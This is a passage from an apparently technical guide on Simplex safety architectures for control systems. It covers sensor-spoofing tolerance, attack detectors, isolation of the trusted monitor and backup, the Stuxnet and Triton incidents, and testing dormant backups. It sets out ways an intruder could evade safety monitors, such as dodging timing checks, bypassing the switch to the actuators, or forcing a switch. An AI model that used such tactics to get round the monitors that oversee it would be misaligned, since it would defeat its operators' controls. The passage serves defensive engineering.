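Al-Eryani's simulated network has six cells in a ring. Its state is each cell's deviation from its target load, and a deviation of 1 counts as overload. When a cell sheds load, that load moves to its neighbours. The monitor reads eight channels. Six, one per cell, are derived from phone reports, which an attacker with phones might falsify. The other two are counters inside base stations, which phones can't rewrite. This arrangement tolerates one corrupt channel, but the simulated attacker controlled two. The measurements had no noise.

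| Monitor | Largest deviation | Switched to backup |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one possible state, with the attacker determining which | 52.9 (unsafe from step 16) | Never |
| Fits one state to all the readings by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches when the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is dangerous | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Same rule, but applied to old states | 18.5 (unsafe from step 16) | Step 18 |

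The least-squares monitor kept the network safe here, but it underestimated the load and is not guaranteed to keep the network safe under a different attack. Switching at the first disagreement was safe, but it stopped using the primary eight steps earlier than the fourth monitor did.

The fifth monitor failed because it did not run the model forward to the present before testing the estimated state. The estimator needs a series of readings and first works out the state at the start of that series, so the monitor tested an old state and switched two steps after the network had become unsafe.

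### Raising the number of corrupt channels it can tolerate

The number of corrupt channels that the ring can tolerate depends on how the operator states the safety condition.

| Safety condition | Corrupt channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| No cell is overloaded | 1 |
| One particular cell is not overloaded | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides are not overloaded | 2 |
| Three cells are not overloaded | 1 |
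| The total load stays within its limit | 3 |

To see why, suppose the cells are numbered 1 to 6, with the counters in cells 1 and 4. Cells 2 and 3 are above their targets, cells 5 and 6 are below theirs by the same amount, and cells 1 and 4 are on target. The counters therefore read normally, and the pattern keeps its shape as load spreads round the ring. Only four phone-derived channels reveal the pattern, so two corrupt ones are enough to make it unclear whether the pattern is real. But the deviations add up to zero, so the pattern can't cause an error in a monitor that checks only the total.

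The gain for a single cell occurs only if that cell has a counter. If the operator cared about cell 2 instead of cell 1, this pattern would keep the limit at one corrupt channel.

Al-Eryani repeated the comparison on 32 networks of different shapes. Stating the condition as total load raised the limit in 78 per cent of them, but never in networks where load passes in one direction along a chain. A higher limit alone is not a good reason to use the total, because one cell can be overloaded while the total is normal.

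Adding a third counter had a larger effect, because the three counters determined the whole state by themselves. The state could be recovered even if all six phone-derived channels were corrupt, provided the attacker couldn't tamper with the counters. If any channel might be corrupt, including the counters, the limit with three counters is two corrupt channels.

The position of the counters matters as much as their number. If the two original counters were in neighbouring cells instead of opposite ones, at least one of them would detect every pattern, and they would determine the state without a third. Al-Eryani's placement search also found that two were enough. Even spacing is the worst way to place two sensors on this ring, although it seems sensible.

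### Why a fitted model can give the wrong number

Engineers usually fit A and C to recorded data. When Al-Eryani did this with 400 samples, the state matrix was wrong by only 0.14 per cent, but according to the rank test, the network could tolerate three corrupt channels instead of one.

The hidden pattern exists because the ring is perfectly symmetrical. A slight fitting error breaks that symmetry in the fitted model, so the pattern has a tiny effect on the counters there. The rank test therefore counts the pattern as visible, although real measurement noise would hide the effect.

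The remedy is to calculate how strongly a dangerous difference affects the readings. Let γ be the smallest effect, per unit of difference in Hx, on the readings left after removing the worst 2q channels. Let v be the largest total noise over the series of readings (the square root of the sum of squares), τ the trigger level, and τ₀ the level up to which the primary should run undisturbed. Al-Eryani's condition is γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀). In one example, γ was 0.913 and τ − τ₀ was 0.1, so the system could tolerate a v of up to about 0.046.

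Ignoring any γ below a cut-off of 0.001 gave the right answer for the fitted model, but only narrowly, because the largest false value was 0.00088. A designer should calculate the cut-off from the noise and repeat the test with several models that fit the data about equally well.

### Switching when any possible state is dangerous

If the sensors can't meet the condition, the monitor can still keep the plant safe by computing every state consistent with the readings and at most q corrupt channels, and switching if any of these states is outside the trigger set. This extends the earlier rule for bounded estimation error to cases where the possible states may lie far apart. If the limits on noise and corrupt channels are right, the true state is always among those computed, so the monitor switches whenever the true state is outside the trigger set, even if some readings are false.

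For the cart with two range sensors, this means using the shorter reading. At 10 m/s, with the earlier margins for estimation error and delay, the trigger distance was 14.7 m, so readings of 20 m and 14 m would make the cart brake. Braking prevents a collision if the 20 m reading is false, but is unnecessary if the 14 m reading is false.

An attacker who controls one of the sensors can therefore stop the cart at any time. A false reading can be enough, although Al-Eryani describes the attacker as having to push the plant to the trigger level. The rule protects safety by giving up availability, and below the required level of observability no monitor can guarantee both. This may be a good trade for a delivery cart, but a forced switch on an aircraft can injure people. False readings injured people on Qantas Flight 72, even though nobody had attacked the aircraft.

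The ambiguity remains after the switch, so a feedback backup may have no command that is safe for every possible state.

### Looking for signs of an attack

An attacker who knows a residual detector's alarm threshold can falsify measurements without triggering the alarm. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the estimation error can become if every sensor is corrupt. In a two-variable example, the error was at most 1.22 in normal operation but could be as large as 19.37 under an undetected attack. In simulation, the plant left the safe set when the safety filter's margin was based on the smaller figure, but stayed inside when it was based on the larger one.

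Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the possible error but causes false alarms. In this example, even a threshold of zero would leave a bound of about 5, because the estimator would no longer receive any real information. The plant in the example was also stable, whereas for an unstable plant the undetected error can grow without limit, so no margin is large enough. Stafström and colleagues suggest first stabilising such a plant with a local controller whose sensors the attacker cannot reach.

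A detector of this kind can also miss a replay attack, in which the attacker substitutes old recordings for live readings. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, note that under some conditions the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. They address this with watermarking, which adds a small secret signal to the commands. Old recordings lack the plant's response to that signal, which helps the detector distinguish them from live readings. Because the signal also disturbs the plant, Chen and colleagues choose it by weighing detection against lost control performance. They also extend the method from linear plants to nonlinear ones.

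In a Simplex system, the verified side should add the watermark after the switch, because a compromised primary could otherwise learn it. The trigger set then needs a margin for the disturbance the watermark causes. Watermarking also can't detect every falsified measurement. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) illustrates the method with a plant that follows y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + w(t), where u includes the secret signal and w is noise. If y is a distance and u a speed command, a is 1 and a constant offset in y cancels out, so readings that are always 6 m too long would still fit the equation. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes that the method can't check a pedestrian counter, because the system has no actuator that moves pedestrians.

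*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) uses a few secure sensors to calculate the range of readings that each suspect sensor could give if it weren't compromised. A reading outside that range proves that the sensor is compromised. The method also makes small changes to the commands, chosen to separate genuine readings from those an attacker would need to send. In simulation, it exposed false satellite and LiDAR positions on a drone. However, a reading inside the range doesn't prove that the sensor is secure, and the method doesn't work without some sensors already known to be secure.

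Comparing messages between software agents is an even weaker safeguard if all the agents depend on data that can be falsified. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five agents on how well their reports agreed. The monitor detected an agent that was simply wrong and cut its score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when false measurements misled all five agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network had left the safe set.

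### Filters that allow for corrupt sensors

A barrier-function filter can also account for corrupt sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues require each command to satisfy the barrier condition in every state that could explain the readings. If the state stays observable when any q sensors are removed, but not when some set of 2q is removed, then without noise there are only finitely many such states, and the filter can check them one by one.

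Tan, Sundar and colleagues added bounded noise, which turns each possible state into a small region, and tested the filter on a drone. The drone had two readings of each horizontal position and velocity component, and the attacker could corrupt any one of the eight readings. As with the cart's two range sensors, the filter may be unable to identify the false reading, so it chooses a command that is safe in either case.

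With an ordinary filter, the real drone strayed more than 3 m from the centre in at least one direction under three of four simulated attacks. The new filter brought it back within this limit each time and kept it there. But the two sets of readings were copies of one signal, and the attack altered one copy. The test shows that the filter can handle conflicting data, but it doesn't show that two real sensors would be independent.

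The safety proof assumes that a suitable command always exists. When the filter found none, it sent the drone a stop command, which worked as a simple backup. This command also depended on the flight controller's own velocity estimate, which the attack hadn't altered. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants.

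### Using the sensors again after an attack

Once a detector has identified a corrupt sensor, the system can stop using it and keep running. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that tracks the probability that each sensor is corrupt, disables those that probably are and tests those whose status is uncertain. The paper criticises switching to a robust controller designed in advance as too conservative.

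This criticism is fair about availability, but the Simplex switch shouldn't depend on such probabilities, because nobody knows when or how often an attacker will strike. The probabilities are more useful for deciding when the primary may take over again. Dropping the wrong sensor can be dangerous, because if the cart drops an uncorrupted range sensor and keeps a corrupt one, it has only two of its three sensors left and can no longer correct the false reading.

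An estimator can also work without knowing in advance which sensors are corrupt. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) presents one and demonstrates it on a model of a low-voltage power grid. Its error bound doesn't depend on the false values, provided that fewer than half the sensors are corrupt and the gaps between samples are limited. A monitor could use this bound in its switching rule, but the reaction delay would have to include the estimator's settling time.

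### Choosing and placing trusted sensors

A trusted sensor is one whose readings the attacker can't falsify. The following procedure works out which sensors need that protection.

1. **List what the safety argument needs to know.** Start with the quantities in the safety limit, then add any others that the backup uses.
2. **Trace how an attacker could change each reading.** Include the physical signal, the sensor, its software and every link to the monitor. Sensors behind the same network gateway can all become corrupt in one break-in, so count them all in q.
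3. **Mark the sensors that the attacker can't influence.** A range sensor with its own wire to the monitor's board resists an attack over the network, but not someone holding a reflector in front of it. If the attacker can shift a reading only by a limited amount, treat that amount as extra noise. Al-Eryani's ring could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 in every phone-derived channel at once.
4. **Test the trusted sensors alone.** If they determine everything on the list from step 1, the other sensors can all be corrupt. One trusted range sensor is enough for the cart, whereas a trusted speed sensor isn't.
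5. **If they fail, find what they can't see.** List the patterns that are invisible to them, add the candidate sensor that reveals the most, and repeat. This greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set, but it did in all five networks on which Al-Eryani compared it with an exhaustive search. For large systems, Al-Eryani gives a faster test based on the eigenvectors of A, which took about three minutes for 503 channels. It loses its advantage when many eigenvalues coincide.
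6. **Allow for noise and model error.** Calculate γ for the trusted sensors and compare it with 2v/(τ − τ₀). Use the worst result from all the models that fit the data.
7. **If enough trusted sensors aren't affordable, calculate q for the full set.** Compare it with the largest number of sensors that one attack in step 2 could corrupt. If q is too small, the monitor has to switch when any possible state is dangerous, and the operator has to accept that an attacker can force a switch.

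When the trusted sensors pass, the monitor and backup should use only those sensors. The primary can still use every sensor because the safety argument doesn't depend on the primary's inputs.

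## Protecting the computers and actuator commands against attack

Even with correct measurements, a Simplex system can fail if an intruder changes the software that uses them or sends the motors a command that bypasses the switch. The safety proof covers a hostile primary as well as a faulty one. But an intruder who has broken into the primary will probably try to break into other parts of the system, and the guarantee depends on which parts they reach.

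| What the intruder controls | Effect on the cart's guarantee |
|---|---|
| The primary only | It still holds for every limit the monitor checks, but the intruder can keep the cart from doing useful work |
| An operating system shared by all three programs | It fails, because the intruder can stop the backup or change the monitor's threshold |
| The monitor | It fails, possibly with no visible sign until the cart doesn't brake |
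| The network | It holds only if the monitor and backup take no measurements, settings or updates from the network |
| A path to the motor driver | It fails, even if the monitor and backup work perfectly |

According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), Simplex mainly protects the controller and its firmware. It protects against bad firmware only if the monitor and backup use different firmware from the primary.

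### Attacks on control and protection systems

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reprogrammed industrial controllers that set the speed of motors. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) recounts how the worm ran the motors far outside their normal range while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The paper warns that a Simplex system would have prevented the damage only if its monitor was checking for that kind of misuse.

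A limit on the current speed may not be enough either, because wear builds up over time. The designer can add a state variable that tracks wear, such as the number of sharp speed changes in the past day, and set a limit for it. The backup then has to be able to stop the wear from increasing, for instance by holding the speed steady.

Intruders have also attacked protection systems directly. In 2017, some reached the safety controllers that were meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that they came through the plant's networks and altered the controllers' firmware in memory, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. Bugs in their Triton malware then caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant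 shut down safely. Investigators found the intrusion while looking into the shutdown.

According to the American agency ICS-CERT, quoted in an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, disabling a safety system doesn't upset a healthy plant, because the safety system doesn't control the plant directly, but it could be very damaging alongside a second attack on the plant itself. The verified side of a Simplex system is a more attractive target because it selects every command and can drive the actuators itself, so an intruder who takes it over doesn't need a second attack.

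### Giving the switch the only path to the actuators

No command may reach an actuator except through the switch. Wiring is the most reliable way to enforce this. If the cart's motor driver has only one input, wired to the switch's output, no software on the primary's computer can bypass the switch.

Engineers often undermine this protection for convenience. For example, an engineer might leave the motor driver's USB service port connected to the primary's computer to log temperatures. If the driver also accepts throttle commands on that port, an intruder in the primary's computer can bypass the switch.

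*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) found a similar weakness on a drone with two computers. An autopilot board kept the drone stable, while a companion computer planned the route and sent instructions over a serial link. Any program on the companion computer could steer the drone with manual commands or crash it with a command to disarm the motors. The rule therefore has to cover every message that changes how an actuator responds, including disarm commands, new control gains and new current limits.

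An attacker can also bypass the switch if it sends its commands over a shared network. Mohan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers got into a car's internal network and could disable the brakes or stop the engine, whatever the driver did. A Simplex switch connected to the brakes through such a network is only one of several devices that can command the brakes.

The survey *SoK: Hardware-supported Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes two ways to protect the path to a device. Logical isolation uses hardware to block access from other software, and cryptographic isolation protects the messages. In a Simplex system that uses cryptographic isolation, the actuator checks a code showing that the message came from the switch and a counter that prevents an intruder from replaying an old message. A path with several hops can use a different method on each hop.

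TrustZone, the protected area in many ARM processors, can provide logical isolation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes PROTC, a TrustZone-based design that protects a drone's devices even when an intruder controls the operating system. Even if the devices are protected, an operating system that can cut the chip's power or slow its clock can disable the brakes without sending them a command. Habeeb and Chen therefore require independent control of power, clock speed and voltage.

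A command can also change after the monitor has approved it. Suppose the cart's primary writes "coast" into shared memory, and the monitor approves it. If the switch reads the command from the same memory, an intruder could replace "coast" with "full throttle" before that read. The monitor should copy the command into private memory, check the copy and send that copy to the switch.

### Detecting an intruder by timing the software

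Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) puts the monitor and backup in an FPGA, as System-Level Simplex does. The FPGA also checks how long the primary's software takes to run. Simple control code does almost the same calculations in every cycle, so its running time hardly changes. An intruder's extra code makes the running time longer, which the FPGA can detect.

The primary's computer sends the FPGA a message when the control task starts and another when it ends. It also sends messages from the idle task, a loop that runs when no other task is running. In the prototype, the control task took about 5 µs out of every 20 ms, so without the idle task's messages an intruder could leave the control task alone and use the other 99.97 per cent of the time.

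A state machine in the FPGA compares the messages with a timing model. The model gives a minimum time and an allowed variation for the control task, for each pass of the idle loop and for the period between control tasks. One cycle in the prototype works as follows:

1. The start message sets a timer running. An end message that arrives within the first 4.6 µs is too early and counts as a violation.
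2. The end message is valid during the next 1.1 µs. If it hasn't arrived after 5.7 µs in total, the control task has run for too long.
3. The idle task then sends its messages, each of which has to arrive within its own, much shorter window.
4. The next control task has to start on schedule, neither too early nor too late.

A message that doesn't fit the current state also counts as a violation. The monitor switches to the backup after any timing violation or when the plant's physical state fails the ordinary Simplex test.

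Mohan and colleagues tested S3A on an inverted pendulum controlled at 50 Hz. Over 100,000 runs, the control code normally took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a spread of about 0.6 µs. The connection to the FPGA added about 0.6 µs of variation, so they set wider limits on execution time of 4.6 and 5.7 µs.

They emulated intrusions by adding a loop of arithmetic to the control code, and even the shortest loop took it outside the normal band. The FPGA could detect such a change within 5.7 µs. With the physical test alone, detection took 100 ms, or five control cycles, after they applied the maximum voltage in the most damaging direction. (The paper's table gives 10,000 µs, which disagrees with both the text and the control rate.)

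The physical test wasn't necessarily too slow, because its job is to switch while the pendulum is still recoverable. The timing test gives an earlier warning, but the guarantee still has to rest on the physical test, since an intruder can evade the timing test in several ways:

- Replacing a control gain with a dangerous value takes no extra time.
- A run that normally takes 4.8 µs can grow by almost 0.9 µs, or about 2,400 cycles, without breaking the upper limit. The paper's claim to catch any change of 0.6 µs is therefore too strong.
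- The messages come from the computer under suspicion, so an intruder with administrator rights might send them on schedule. Mohan and colleagues suggest letting the FPGA read the processor's counters directly, which would make some measurements harder to fake.
- In the prototype, the timing messages covered one processor core while two others ran the rest of Linux. Malicious code on those two cores might not have affected the timing.

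The method also needs software whose running time varies very little. Mohan and colleagues disabled interrupts during the control task and turned off a core that shared its cache. Even so, a few runs took much longer because other devices were using the same connection. At 50 Hz, a few such delays in 100,000 runs could cause several false switches in 33 minutes.

Sending a timing message takes the processor only 0.05 µs, so code with several branches can signal which branch it is taking and have a separate time limit for each. This would help with a conventional controller that has a few modes. The running time of a large neural network on a busy graphics processor probably varies too much for such tight limits.

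### Keeping a compromised primary away from the devices

In *VirtualDrone*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2017) assume that an intruder has full control of the virtual machine in which the primary runs. The host system, outside the virtual machine, controls the real sensors, motors and telemetry radio. Small programs on the host pass sensor readings into the virtual machine and motor commands out of it.

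Yoon and colleagues decided against letting a virtual machine operate its own emulated version of each sensor, because an intruder could change a sensor's settings or keep it too busy for the backup to use. Their compass, for example, needs 10 ms after a request to produce a reading, and a second request during that time could spoil it.

In a test of the design on a quadcopter, killing the flight controller in mid-air left the drone flying without control for about 300 ms before the backup took over and stabilised it. The host switched to the backup after the drone's attitude errors exceeded a threshold three times in a row. The same rule worked in a test that raised a control gain to 180 times its normal value. Running the system had no noticeable effect on battery use, because the onboard computing needed at most 5 W, while the motors needed well over 100 W.

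The host probably spent most of the 300 ms waiting for the errors to grow. Yoon and colleagues preferred this test to a heartbeat because an intruder can imitate a heartbeat. But the virtual machine normally sent motor commands 200 times a second, so the host could have detected missing commands within a few cycles. Using both tests would catch a dead controller quickly and still catch a hostile one once the errors grew.

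The host can also enforce limits that an intruder would otherwise turn off. In one flight, malicious code disabled the geo-fence, which keeps the drone out of no-fly zones, and sent the drone into one. Yoon and colleagues then put a simple geo-fence on the host, where code in the virtual machine couldn't change it.

These tests don't establish a Simplex guarantee, because the thresholds came from flights with extreme manoeuvres rather than from a calculated recoverable set, and the backup was the same ArduPilot software as the primary. The host's copy also processed radio messages before passing them on, so a message that exploited a flaw in ArduPilot might have compromised both copies. A simpler program that accepted only a few fixed message formats would reduce this risk.

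### Starving the backup of computing resources

An intruder can disable the backup without accessing its code, for example by using up the memory bandwidth it needs. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes how to defend a drone against this kind of attack. The primary runs in a Docker container, a restricted environment that shares the host's operating-system kernel.

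The framework gives the container one of the four processor cores and stops its programs from raising their own priority. A kernel module called MemGuard limits how often that core can access memory, and a network filter limits how many packets the container can send. A monitor on the host switches to the backup if the gap between motor commands is too long or the drone's attitude errors are too large.

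In one test, the container ran only a program that accessed memory as fast as possible, so the drone's controller must have been running on the host, on cores the attacker couldn't use. The drone drifted and soon crashed without MemGuard, but wobbled briefly and recovered with it.

In another test, a program in the container flooded the host with network packets. The drone flew in widening circles until it broke the attitude rule, and the monitor then stopped the incoming messages and switched to the backup controller. The monitor also recovered the drone after the attacker shut down the primary controller.

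Chen and colleagues chose a container because it uses less processor time than a virtual machine. The four cores were idle 95 to 99 per cent of the time with one container running, compared with 77 to 86 per cent with one virtual machine. But the virtual machine emulated an older type of processor, which probably made it slower than the hardware-assisted one in VirtualDrone. A container also isolates programs less well than a virtual machine, because an intruder could use a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host to take control of the host.

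### Checking the brakes inside a protected area

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses TrustZone to protect a checker on the same microcontroller as the primary. It assumes an intruder can change the primary's code, settings or output while the primary runs. The checker keeps its own copy of the controller's inputs and settings, and starts a recovery procedure if an output is late or the machine doesn't respond as expected.

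Their example is an antilock braking system, which controls wheel slip. Slip is 0 when a wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks, and in this system braking works best at about 0.12. For a stable linear control loop, engineers can calculate an envelope that the slip should stay inside as it settles:

setpoint ± e^(−ωₙξt)

Here the setpoint is the target slip, t is the time since braking began, ωₙ is the loop's natural frequency, and ξ measures how quickly its oscillations die away. The designers calculate ωₙ and ξ in advance, so the checker can store them in protected memory.

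Longari and colleagues simulated a car slowing from 35 to 5 m/s while an attacker changed the target slip. After detecting the attack, the system switched to a second, unaltered controller.

| Target slip | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | None |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
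| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

CyFence removed nearly all the extra distance that the strongest attack caused. With the check in place, the moderate attack did more harm than the strongest one because it took longer to detect. An intruder who knew the envelope might find a more harmful value than the three tested.

The formula itself causes part of the detection delay. At t = 0, the envelope extends 1 above and below the target, so it covers every possible slip from 0 to 1. The checker therefore can't detect even a locked wheel until the envelope narrows. Longari and colleagues argue that attacks inside the envelope need no response because the system is still behaving as expected. In a Simplex system, the designer would also have to show that the car is recoverable from every state the envelope allows. The published formula also leaves out uncertainty in the model of the car.

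On a real microcontroller, the extra work took 27 µs with a lookup table and 502 µs with a standard maths library. The first is a negligible part of the 5 ms control cycle, but the second is a tenth of it. The braking results come only from simulation.

*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) proposes checking only some actuator commands, using game theory to help protect actuators within real-time deadlines. This saves time, but a Simplex system would need a strict limit on how many commands in a row could go unchecked. If the monitor checks each command with probability one half, the chance that any given ten commands in a row all go unchecked is only about 1 in 1,000, but the cart could accelerate for half a second during them. The designer would have to include the longest permitted gap between checks in the reaction delay.

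### Running a trusted planner beside a hostile Linux system

Trusted programs often need services such as networking and file storage from an ordinary operating system like Linux. A normal request makes the program wait for a reply, so an attacker who controls that system could freeze the program by never replying. Ringmaster avoids this by letting the program put its request in a shared-memory queue, keep working, and check for a reply in a later cycle.

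Habeeb and Chen used this approach for the route planner on their two-computer drone. A small operating system on the protected side of TrustZone controlled the serial link to the autopilot and the LiDAR that detected obstacles. It also interrupted Linux at fixed intervals, so Linux couldn't take all the processor time.

In a test of Ringmaster, an obstacle came into view of a drone's LiDAR during flight. Without protection, an attacker could kill the planner, and the drone would fail to avoid the obstacle. With Ringmaster, the drone avoided it even when an attack used up the system's resources or crashed Linux.

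The protected operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux, so it is more practical to review. Habeeb and Chen tested their code but did not prove it correct. They also assume that other methods prevent attacks on memory bandwidth, like the one that crashed the drone in the container experiment. A combined design would need a control like MemGuard.

Ringmaster doesn't include a physical Simplex test, but it would be a suitable place to run a Simplex system's monitor and backup while the primary stays in Linux.

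### What an attacker can still do

| Design | What it relies on | What it leaves open | How an attacker could end the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3A | The FPGA and the engineers allowed to change it | False measurements, and harmful behaviour that neither test covers | Disturb the timing of the control code |
| VirtualDrone | The host system and its virtual-machine software | False satellite positions and other physical attacks | Forge the radio command that sends the drone home |
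| Container framework | The host kernel, Docker and the hardware | Every attack except resource exhaustion | Stop the primary from sending motor commands |
| CyFence | TrustZone and sensor data from the network | False network data, and attacks inside the envelope | Push the machine outside the envelope, if the recovery procedure is a shutdown |
| Ringmaster | Its protected operating system and the hardware | False data from outside, physical attacks and flaws in the processor | Withhold the network data that the mission needs |

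Only S3A puts the monitor and backup on a different chip from the primary. In the other designs, a flaw in the chip's isolation could expose the trusted software. Someone with physical access could bypass any of the five designs by rewiring the actuators.

An intruder who controls the primary can always stop its useful work by sending no commands, even if the system never raises a false alarm. False alarms matter more when they let someone who hasn't broken in do the same. In S3A, for example, an ordinary program that disturbed the cache or data bus might be enough to force a switch away from the primary.

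The harm from a forced switch depends on what the backup does. CyFence's second braking controller still stops the car, so a forced switch does little harm, but Longari and colleagues suggest a complete shutdown for some robots. VirtualDrone's radio command sends the drone home, and Yoon and colleagues consider this the worst that a forged command could do. They are right only if the drone has its correct position, because false satellite signals could lead it somewhere else.

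Returning control to the primary needs more protection than switching away from it. An intruder who can forge the return command, or wait for an automatic return, gets another chance to attack. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, a person has to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network can drive again. A compromised network could keep forcing stops, but it couldn't restart the rover by itself. After a suspected intrusion, the operator should reload the primary's software before returning control to it.

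### Updating the trusted side

A malicious update could give an intruder control of the monitor and backup without breaking any isolation. Yoon and colleagues allow updates to the secure side only by someone with physical access, and S3A relies on authorised engineers for updates. CyFence keeps the primary's code outside the protected area, partly so that routine updates don't have to change protected memory.

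Local updates are safer but take longer to reach every machine. The manufacturer of the safety controllers in the Triton attack released a fixed version in June 2018, but the FBI reported in 2022 that vulnerable older versions were still in use. The owner of a Simplex system should therefore keep a list of the software on every monitor and backup, and plan visits to update them.

The FBI's advice for industrial safety controllers also suits Simplex hardware. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, a separate network, and engineering computers that never connect to any other network. Data should leave through a one-way gateway, and operators should see an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the programming position. On the cart, the monitor's board could send its logs over a wire with no return connection, and a key switch could disconnect the programming port during normal operation.

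## Testing the switch and the idle backup before relying on them

A backup can stop working long before anyone needs it. Suppose the cart has an emergency brake that only the backup uses, and its cable breaks in March. The primary uses another brake for ordinary stops, so nobody notices until September, when the monitor switches to the backup and the cart doesn't slow down. A separate brake avoids shared wear but adds a part that can fail without anyone noticing.

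Engineers call this a dormant or latent failure. Such failures contributed to some aircraft accidents and incidents, and earlier design standards did too little to control them. Partly for this reason, the US aviation regulator's rule *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) tightened the requirements for large aircraft.

In many Simplex designs the backup computes a command in every cycle, so normal operation exercises its program often. The dormant parts are usually downstream of that program, such as the switch's backup position, the brake valve, or code that runs only in states the primary normally avoids.

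### How often to test

If a test finds every failure, the average share of time for which the backup is broken is roughly

failure rate × test interval / 2.

The chance that the backup fails between two tests is its failure rate times the test interval. The failure can happen at any point in the interval, so the backup stays broken for half the interval on average. With one failure per 100,000 hours, the backup is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time if it is tested every 1,000 hours, and 0.005 per cent if it is tested every 10 hours. If the primary needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours, a rescue will fail about once every 2 million hours on the first schedule and about once every 200 million on the second.

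NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) adds a term for failures after the backup has taken over, equal to the failure rate while running multiplied by the running time. For a drone that needs half an hour to fly home, this term is 0.0005 per cent at the same failure rate. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is wrong for brakes and other parts that wear out.

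The assumption that tests find every failure matters more. Suppose a self-test every 10 hours finds 90 per cent of failures, and only a full inspection every 5,000 hours finds the rest. The failures found by the self-test contribute 0.0045 per cent, and the rest contribute 0.25 per cent, over 50 times as much. Running the self-test more often would barely reduce the total, so it would be more effective to make the self-test detect a larger share of failures.

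Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include two more contributions to the chance that the backup is unavailable. A defect present from the start that no test checks for, such as a wrong constant, adds the same amount however short the interval between tests. Testing also adds to it if the machine runs without its backup meanwhile. One minute of such testing every 10 hours adds 0.17 per cent, over 30 times the 0.005 per cent that the schedule was meant to achieve, so these tests are best done while the cart is parked.

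For a latent failure that designers can't eliminate, the FAA guidance accompanying the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a failure rate times exposure time of at most 1 in 1,000. A component that fails once per 100,000 hours would therefore need a test at least every 100 hours. But this limit yields one catastrophe per billion flight hours when combined with a second failure that happens about once per million hours. If a learned primary needs its backup every 1,000 hours, the same limit would yield one catastrophe per million hours, so the backup needs much more frequent tests.

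### Self-tests and planned handovers

The FAA prefers continuous monitoring where practical, then automatic checks such as a self-test at power-up. It regards scheduled maintenance as a poor substitute for either. In a Simplex system, continuous monitoring can confirm that the backup's command arrives every cycle, that the switch is in the position the monitor commanded, and that the stored constants still match their checksum.

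At power-up, the system can feed the monitor one stored state just inside the trigger set and one just outside. The monitor should approve the first and switch to the backup on the second. The cart can then apply each brake in turn while its motor pushes gently against it. If the wheels turn, that brake has failed. A hardware interlock needs to block the stored states from reaching the monitor before the cart moves. Otherwise, if test mode were left on by mistake, the monitor would check those states instead of the cart's actual state.

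A planned handover tests the whole chain at once. With the cart moving at 3 m/s on a clear floor, the operator triggers the switch to the backup and measures how far the cart travels. It should stop within 2 m even if the reaction delay is at its 0.2 s limit and the primary is accelerating. If this test is done at the start of every 10-hour shift, most dormant failures go unnoticed for no more than one shift. The test also reveals problems that a parked test misses, such as a jump in the command or a badly initialised integrator.

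A successful handover under gentle conditions is weak evidence that the backup will work at the edge of the recoverable set, where the actuators may reach their limits. Engineers have to test those states in simulation or on a test track. They should also test the return to the primary, since control passes in both directions.

### When the switch itself fails

Operators will notice a switch stuck on the backup because the machine stops doing its job, but a switch stuck on the primary has no effect until the backup is needed. A switch can also pass no command, or half of each controller's command, which the actuator's own timeout should catch.

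NASA gives two ways relay contacts can fail to open: the coil stays energised, or the contacts stick. The designer can make the first less likely by wiring the relay so that it passes the primary's command only while the coil has power. A broken wire or a flat battery then switches control to the backup. This wiring doesn't help if the contacts weld together, but the designer can, for example, add a second relay in series so that either one can disconnect the primary.

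That second relay can hide a failure of the first, because if one welds shut and the other opens, the handover works and the test passes even though the cart has lost its spare. The self-test therefore has to open each relay separately and confirm that the primary's signal disappears each time. A current surge could still weld both relays, a common-cause fault that separate tests won't prevent.

### Planning a fault-injection campaign

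In a fault-injection campaign, engineers deliberately cause faults and check how the system responds. They usually test the real computers with a simulated machine first, then with the real machine restrained, and finally with it moving freely. Each test needs a time limit for recovery set beforehand, because otherwise almost any successful recovery will seem fast enough.

For most faults on the cart, the earlier delay budget sets the limit. The backup's command should reach the brakes within 80 ms, including a wait of up to 50 ms for the next decision cycle, and full braking should follow within another 50 ms.

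| Fault, in order of testing | How to inject it | Expected response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
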